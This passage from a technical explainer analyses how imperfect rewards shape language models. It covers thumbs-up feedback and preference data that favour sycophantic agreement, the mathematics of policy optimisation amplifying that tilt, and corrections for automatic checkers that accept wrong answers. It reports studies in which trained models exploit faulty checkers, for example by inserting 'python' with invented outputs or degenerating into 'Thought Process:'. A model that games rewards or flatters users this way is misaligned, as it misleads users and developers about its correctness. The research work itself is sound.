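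Agreement may also make satisfied users more likely to vote. If they vote 4% of the time after an agreeing answer and 2% after a correcting one, the gap grows by $\log 2$, from 0.4 to about 1.1. Subtracting the exact bonus of 1.0 would still leave the agreeing answer ahead by about 0.1. Counting the answers without a vote doesn't solve this. For each kind of answer, the developer would know only the shares of thumbs up and thumbs down, but would need to find three unknowns: the share of satisfied users, the chance that a satisfied user votes, and the chance that a dissatisfied user votes.

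### Evidence for an agreement bonus

The most direct evidence that people rate agreement more highly comes from two randomised experiments with 1,604 participants in total, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In one experiment, participants read advice about a conflict in which most people thought the user was in the wrong. In the other, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. In both, participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than answers that didn't simply take the user's side. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again.

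Preference data show a weaker pattern. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers on 23 features, then used a regression to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the most predictive features, but no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers. Training against a reward model used for Anthropic's Claude 2 increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice and found more emotional validation and indirect language in preferred answers, but no difference on its two other measures of sycophancy.

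These studies don't show how often the preferred agreement was justified. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used a language model to judge how agreeable each answer was and whether the user's claim was valid. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, the last column of the table shows how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

| Data set | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Difference on invalid moral claims |
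|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | −2.3 points |

With ties excluded, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two data sets and 52% in the third. These percentages don't measure the bonus $b$, because agreeing with a valid claim is part of a good answer and the comparison doesn't control for quality. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data do not support the simple account that raters generally prefer flattery. They add that a reward model could learn to associate agreement with reward even when the agreement is justified, much as it can learn to use length as a substitute for quality.

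Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. That person may hold the mistaken belief in the prompt and prefer an answer that confirms it. Nobody has tested this directly. The large difference for Chatbot Arena fits the conjecture, since its visitors judge answers to their own prompts, but the three data sets also differ in their prompts, raters and instructions. If the conjecture is right, it also applies to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because users give them to answers to their own prompts.

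### Adding thumbs to a primary reward

Suppose a developer adds the thumbs reward, multiplied by a weight $w$, to a primary reward that penalises flattery. Let $p$ be the correcting answer's lead under the primary reward, and let $g$ be the agreeing answer's lead under the thumbs reward. The agreeing answer's net lead is then

$$wg - p$$

which is positive when $w > p/g$. In the example above, $g$ is 0.4. If $p$ is 0.2, the combined reward favours the agreeing answer once $w$ exceeds 0.5. The last column shows how often the ideal policy gives the agreeing answer, assuming that it started at 50% and that the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, as in earlier examples.

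| Weight of the thumbs reward | Net lead of the agreeing answer | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.20 | 12% |
| 0.4 | −0.04 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.6 | +0.04 | 60% |
| 1.0 | +0.20 | 88% |

The numbers in this illustration are invented, since OpenAI's posts on the GPT-4o update don't give the weights or the size of either lead. The critical weight depends on the scale of the rewards, so doubling every thumbs score would halve it. Agreement increases well before the sign changes. At a weight of 0.4, it is more than three times what the primary reward alone produces.

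The same arithmetic shows one way several changes could have combined. With a weight of 0.3, the thumbs add 0.12 to the agreeing answer's lead, which is still negative at −0.08. If another change also adds 0.12, neither is enough alone, but together they put the agreeing answer ahead by 0.04.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable experiment that Meta ran on its own chatbot. Users reacted with a heart to about 0.1% of messages. Hearts were concentrated in uses such as emotional bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and people often gave them at the end of a conversation. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, weighted 0.7 and 0.3.

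| Weight of the heart reward | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. In the original data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart, and the model with the highest weight sometimes produced repeated goodbyes for no reason. An A/B test that counted only hearts would have favoured that model.

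Han and colleagues show that a sparse yes-or-no signal can change a model's tone and reduce its score on another reward. They did not measure agreement with false beliefs, so their results support only part of the account of GPT-4o. They also applied the three rewards to different sets of prompts during training, so the formula for the critical weight doesn't apply directly.

### How policy training enlarges a reward tilt

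Shapira and colleagues analyse the effect of training a policy on a reward that favours agreement. If $k = 1/\beta$ is the optimisation strength, the ideal policy described earlier multiplies the probability of an answer with reward $r$ by $e^{kr}/Z$, where $Z = E[e^{kr}]$.

Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it corrects it. The rate of agreement before training is $E[A]$, and the rate afterwards is $E[A\,e^{kr}]/Z$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

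$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{E[A\,e^{kr}] - E[A]\,E[e^{kr}]}{Z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, e^{kr})}{Z}$$

All averages are over answers from the policy before training. The covariance is positive and agreement rises exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{kr}$ than correcting ones.

Suppose half the policy's answers agree with the user and half correct the user, with a reward of 0.5 for every agreeing answer and 0 for every correcting one. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5k}$. At $k = 1$, the odds rise from 1 to 1.65 and agreement rises from 50% to 62%. Agreement reaches 88% at $k = 4$ and exceeds 99% at $k = 10$, which corresponds to the earlier $\beta$ of 0.1. The rewards are the same in each case, so the increase comes entirely from stronger optimisation.

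Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears if the policy already gives the correct answer almost every time, because it then produces few agreeing answers to favour. This protection weakens as $k$ increases. If only 1% of answers agree at the start, the same gap of 0.5 raises agreement to 7% at $k = 4$ but to 60% at $k = 10$.

When rewards vary within each group, whether agreement rises or falls can depend on how strong the optimisation is. For small $k$, $e^{kr}$ is close to $1 + kr$, so agreement rises if agreeing answers have the higher average reward. For larger $k$, a few very high rewards can outweigh a difference in averages. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 5. The agreeing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5. Starting from 50%, agreement rises to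 51% at $k = 0.1$ but falls to 15% at $k = 1$. If the roles were reversed, a few highly rewarded flattering answers could increase agreement even though correcting answers had the higher average reward.

### From votes to the reward

The next step is to ask what kind of votes produce a higher average reward for agreement. Shapira and colleagues consider every pair made up of one agreeing and one correcting answer, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing one:

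$$B = E\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing beats correcting})}{P(\text{correcting beats agreeing})}\right]$$

If the votes fit the Bradley–Terry model, $B$ equals the gap between the two groups' average rewards. A positive $B$ therefore means weak optimisation will increase agreement.

$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers win most votes, because a few lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose a correcting answer is compared with ten equally probable agreeing answers. Nine of them each win 60% of their votes, a log-odds of 0.41, while the tenth wins only 1%, a log-odds of −4.60. Agreeing answers win 54% of all votes, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so weak optimisation makes agreement slightly less common.

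This exception disappears quickly as optimisation gets stronger. If the policy starts at 50%, agreement falls only while $k$ is below about 0.1, and by less than 0.1 percentage points. At $k = 1$, agreement rises to 57%, because training nearly eliminates the one bad answer and favours the other nine. The average log-odds therefore indicate the initial direction of training, but not necessarily the final result.

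If the votes don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, a positive $B$ may not even give the initial direction. Shapira and colleagues give a four-answer example in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward favours correction by 0.07. They also prove that the sign is reliable if $B$ is large enough relative to the model's errors. For example, if all actual and predicted vote shares for these pairs lie between 10% and 90%, and the predictions are off by one percentage point on average, any $B$ above about 0.11 guarantees a higher average reward for agreement.

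### A test on open reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement, using factual questions from Sharma and colleagues. In some prompts the user suggests an answer, and in others the user challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to be accurate and to correct mistakes. Three open reward models, ranging from 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128 answers.

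The reward models gave correcting answers the higher average score on most prompts, but favoured agreeing answers on roughly 30% to 40%. They favoured agreement slightly more often when the user challenged the first answer than when the user suggested an answer. The larger reward models did no better than the smallest.

They then tested whether these tilts predict a policy's behaviour under best-of-$N$ selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers. This selection also favours agreement when agreeing answers score higher. If half of a policy's answers agree, and an agreeing answer outscores a correcting one 60% of the time, the better of two answers agrees in 55% of cases. In the experiment, increasing $N$ made agreement more common on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less common where it had favoured correction.

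The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so this result was likely. It is still informative because the answers used to measure the tilt came from a different language model. In a separate comparison, a policy trained with RLHF agreed with users' mistakes more often than the model it started from. That comparison combined all the prompts, so it doesn't test whether the tilt on each prompt predicted the direction of change.

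The size of the tilt is less certain, because the two sets of instructions may have changed more about the answers than whether they agreed with the user. Answers written to support the user could also be warmer or more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts contained no mistake to correct, such as a published example in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are much smaller than many that companies use. Most importantly, the experiment measured reward models, not human votes, so it doesn't show that a bias among raters caused the tilts.

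Shapira and colleagues also propose a correction, which subtracts an amount $\lambda$ from the reward of every answer that agrees with a false belief. Let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average values of $e^{kr}$ for agreeing and correcting answers. If $m_1$ is larger, the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{k}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

If $m_1$ isn't larger, no penalty is needed. In the example with a reward gap of 0.5, $\lambda$ is 0.5 at every strength of optimisation, and agreement stays at 50%. They prove that this penalty produces the policy closest to the one ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that agree with the false belief no more often than before training.

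The correction prevents an increase in sycophancy but doesn't remove any that existed before training. It also requires a way to tell whether the user's belief is false and whether the answer agrees with it, and a thumbs-up or thumbs-down records neither. Users often imply their beliefs instead of stating them, and a policy could learn to agree in ways that an automatic detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, so nobody knows yet whether it would preserve the other benefits of training better than a simpler penalty.

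## An automatic checker that sometimes marks wrong answers correct

In mathematics and programming, developers can often train a model without human judgments. A program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

An automatic checker may reject a correct answer (a false negative), such as "0.5" when the key contains "1/2", or accept a wrong one (a false positive), such as a faulty program that passes because there are too few tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of such errors. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language model used as a checker produced 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

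Let $f$ be the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts and $g$ the share of right answers that it rejects. If both rates are constant and known, a simple formula recovers the true success rate.

### Correcting a share for known errors

The formula comes from medicine. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have a disease, and derived a correction. Let $p$ be the true share and $q$ the share who test positive. People with the disease contribute $(1-g)p$ to the positives, and people without it contribute $f(1-p)$, so

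$$q = (1-g)p + f(1-p) = f + (1-f-g)\,p$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q - f}{1 - f - g}$$

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies this correction to 225 pregnant women in East Africa who took a rapid HIV test. Twelve of them (5.3%) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test had missed 13 of 221 infected people ($g = 0.059$) and wrongly flagged 1 of 32 uninfected people ($f = 0.031$). The corrected prevalence is $(0.053 - 0.031)/0.910$, or 2.4%. About seven of the twelve positive results were probably false, although the formula can't identify which seven.

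The checker's two error rates are enough to correct the share of answers it marks correct, whereas the technician with the lamp on the water tank had to know the shape of the noise distribution to correct the share of yes reports.

### The order of two policies

In training, $p$ is the policy's true success rate and $q$ is its expected reward. If the checker's error rates are the same for two policies, their expected rewards differ by $1 - f - g$ times the difference in their success rates. The table compares a policy that is right 50% of the time with one that is right 70% of the time.

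| $f$ | $g$ | $1 - f - g$ | Reward if right 50% of the time | Reward if right 70% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The better policy earns more as long as $f + g$ is below 1. When the sum equals 1, the checker accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so every policy earns the same. Above 1, the worse policy earns more. A developer who knows the rates can still use the formula, because dividing by a negative number restores the order, but one who doesn't know them would train the policy to give wrong answers.

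A developer therefore needs the correction to find out how often a policy is right, but not to find out which policy is better, as long as $f + g$ is below 1.

### When the correction is too expensive

The share of passes among $n$ answers has variance $q(1-q)/n$. The correction divides the share by $1 - f - g$, so it divides the variance by the square of that number:

$$\text{Var}(\hat{p}) = \frac{q(1-q)}{n\,(1-f-g)^2}$$

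Suppose a policy is right half the time and the two error rates are equal. The next table shows how many answers a developer has to check to get a standard error of one percentage point. The last column shows the estimate the developer would get, even with unlimited data, if they believed $f$ to be one percentage point higher than it is.

| $f$ and $g$ | $1 - f - g$ | Answers needed | Estimate if $f$ is assumed one point too high |
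|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2,500 | 49.5% |
| 0.20 | 0.6 | 6,944 | 49.2% |
| 0.40 | 0.2 | 62,500 | 47.4% |
| 0.45 | 0.1 | 250,000 | 44.4% |
| 0.49 | 0.02 | 6.25 million | 0% |

The formula is valid in every row, but it is useless in practice in the last one because the developer would have to check millions of answers and know the error rates to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

Uncertainty about error rates can make the corrected estimate imprecise even for a good test. In the HIV example, $1 - f - g$ is 0.91, yet the corrected prevalence of 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 points. About four-fifths of the variance comes from estimating $f$ from only 32 uninfected people in the validation study, so testing unlimited numbers of women would still leave a standard error of about 3.3 points.

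### An error rate that the policy controls

So far, every policy has faced the same error rates. Suppose the checker has $f = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$ for plainly written answers, but accepts 60% of wrong answers written in a certain style, such as opening with a confident outline. A plain policy that is right half the time earns $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.55$. A policy that uses the style and is right only 30% of the time earns $0.6 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.69$.

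The worse policy now earns more reward, although $f + g$ is below 1 in both styles. It earns as much as a plain policy that is right 70% of the time, so correcting its reward with the plain rates would give a success rate of 70%. Even a policy that used the style and was never right would earn 0.60, more than the plain policy that is right half the time.

An average error rate doesn't help. If the two policies write equally many answers, the checker accepts 43% of all the wrong ones. Using $f = 0.433$ for both policies gives estimated success rates of 25% for the plain one and 55% for the other, when the true rates are 50% and 30%. The estimates average 40%, which is right for the two policies together, but they put the worse policy ahead. Using any other single pair of error rates for both policies would do the same if the rates sum to less than 1, because the formula then always gives a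 higher estimate for a higher reward.

The correction works again if the developer has separate error rates for each style. With $f = 0.6$ and $g = 0.1$ for the second policy, the formula gives $(0.69 - 0.6)/0.3 = 30\%$. Edwards and colleagues recommend the same approach in medicine, with separate error rates for each group of patients when a test's accuracy differs between groups. If a policy mixes styles, the developer has to record the style of each answer, correct each style's pass rate and then combine the results.

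To measure the rate for each style, the developer needs answers in that style whose correctness is known from another source. The developer also has to know which style matters. The rates can change during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker without an answer key accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's.

### Scoring answers against their group

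Many developers use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the policy writes several answers to the same question. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and answers with a negative $A_i$ less probable.

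If the checker marks wrong answers correct at a constant rate $f$ and right answers wrong at a constant rate $g$, the average reward is $f$ for wrong answers and $1 - g$ for right ones. The gap between them is $1 - f - g$, so the errors weaken the push towards right answers without reversing it, as long as $f + g$ is below 1. A constant added to every reward would cancel, as it does in a pairwise comparison, but false positives turn only some zeros into ones, at random.

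*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, $\sigma$, leaves an average gap of $(1 - f - g)/\sigma$ between right and wrong answers. For a policy that is right half the time, the gap is 2 with a perfect checker and about 1.4 with $f = 0.2$ and $g = 0.1$.

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that this scoring also cancels the Rogan–Gladen correction. If a developer replaces each reward $r$ with $(r - f)/(1 - f - g)$, subtracting the average removes the shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes the rescaling, so the policy receives the same updates as without the correction. Their corrected methods therefore do not divide by the group's standard deviation.

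Subtracting the group's average reward cancels an error linked to style only if every answer in the group shares the style. If one wrong answer is plain and another uses the favoured style, their expected rewards are 0.2 and 0.6, and the styled answer still leads by 0.4 after the subtraction. If every answer uses the style, none gains a lead from it, but the gap between right and wrong answers falls from 0.7 to 0.3. Cai and colleagues show that a correction with constant rates leaves a bias when, among equally correct answers, the checker's marks are correlated with features that training can make more common.

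### Experiments with random flips

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs and randomly reversed some of the checker's marks. As their theory predicts, accuracy rose when $f + g$ was below 1 and fell when it was above 1. The theory also predicts that when $f + g$ is below 1, the checker's errors slow training but don't change the final accuracy.

*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) concludes instead that random flips strictly lower the final accuracy, though the policy still improves on its starting version. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy probably explains the difference, since Rad and colleagues leave it out of their main analysis. If a policy starts out right 20% of the time and the penalty weight $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy under a perfect checker is right more than 99.9% of the time. When $1 - f - g$ is 0.3, training multiplies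 the odds of a right answer by only $e^3$, and the ideal policy is right 83% of the time.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, compared several kinds of random error while training Qwen3 8B on short Python problems. In one version they reversed every test result for a whole group of answers, and in another they did so for single answers. They drew new errors each time a problem appeared in training. The table also includes results from Lv and colleagues (2025), who reversed the marks for whole questions, and the figures that Gupta and Joshi report for Rad and colleagues' experiment.

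| Model and task | Random errors | Score with errors | Score without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 40% of questions | 72.0% | 75.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of groups | 89.1% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, Python | 10% of single answers | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | $1-f-g = 0.3$, mostly false negatives | 16.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python | $1-f-g = 0.3$, mostly false positives | 14.6% | 20.8% |

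Each score for Qwen3 8B is its best average share of tests passed. Before training, the model scored 48.7%. Reversing 20% of groups lowered its score in late evaluations by less than a point, although the 95% interval includes a loss of up to 2.9 points. Reversing 40% or more hurt performance substantially.

Flips of whole groups are easier to tolerate because they reverse the sign of every $A_i$ in the group. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of groups is reversed, the average update is $1 - 2\varepsilon$ times the correct one. Flips of single answers have the same effect on the average reward but seem to do more harm, although this comparison rests on only two to six training runs per setting. One likely reason is that they create differences in reward between equally good answers. When eight answers are all right, a perfect checker gives them equal rewards and training makes no change. If each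 mark has a 10% chance of being wrong, 57% of such groups have at least one right answer marked wrong, and training then discourages that answer.

Some models tolerate less noise than the theory predicts. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the marks, even though $1 - f - g$ was still 0.4.

### Experiments with errors tied to a pattern

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random flips with errors that depend on an answer's content. They trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a computer can always solve correctly. They made the checker wrong in specific ways and measured how often the trained models were actually right on new sums.

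| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common mathematical format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
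| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The checker that rewarded "python" made both models much worse than they were before training, when they were right 20.6% and 16.2% of the time. Its false-positive rate started low because few answers contained the word, but rose as training made the word common.

"Certainly" and "python" had different effects because the models wrote different things with each word. They put "Certainly" in front of mostly correct working. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer earned a reward of 1, so rewards within each group hardly differed and accuracy stopped improving. With "python", the models wrote something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. Training rewarded this habit and discouraged the plain working that had produced right answers.

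Egashira and colleagues also tested many three-word phrases as triggers. Before training, "to the result" appeared in 12.1% of answers and "reason step by" in 12.8%, so the error rates were similar at the start. After training, the model was right 68% of the time with the first phrase and 2% with the second. Answers containing "to the result" had been better than average, while "reason step by" usually appeared in answers that repeated the instructions. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the true value made fewer errors at the start than one that accepted them on both sides, but the models trained with it did worse.

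A checker's error does no harm if the policy never triggers it. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen never wrote "python", and it learned about as well as with a perfect checker. The error also had no effect when the checker accepted answers containing "python" only half the time, presumably because a right answer then received twice the average reward of a wrong answer containing the word.

False negatives tied to a pattern did less damage, because a policy can avoid the pattern and still give right answers. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. Both then learned to do the sums, but later than usual.

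Cai and colleagues found a larger effect from false negatives whose rate varied by format. Their checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Training with this checker lowered the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on six sets of mathematics problems from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with two corrections that assume constant error rates raised the score to 31.2% and 31.9% instead. No format gave wrong answers an advantage, which may be why assuming constant rates worked well enough. But the corrected methods also scale the rewards differently, so part of the gain may come from the scaling.

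Real checkers can have exploitable patterns too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Yulai Zhao and colleagues (2025) in which an AI judge tended to accept answers that began with a standard opening. After training, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". Adding more AI judges may not help much, since another study in the survey found that nine leading judges were equivalent to only about two independent votes.

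Other natural errors have no single phrase that triggers them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies wrong programs that pass because the tests cover too few cases, and describes them as honest attempts that happen to be wrong. These errors are still systematic, because the same programs pass every time. Gupta and Joshi list an experiment with such tests in which the false positives raised the training reward by 8.37 points but hardly affected accuracy on new problems.

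Egashira and colleagues also used a perfect checker for some of the training steps. When they used it for one step in ten, accuracy kept rising with "Certainly" and with near misses. With "python", the models still collapsed at that rate, but not when every second step used the perfect checker. In most cases, the models kept using the rewarded pattern but learned to combine it with correct working. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so it no longer favoured any of them, and the models learned only from the steps with the perfect checker.
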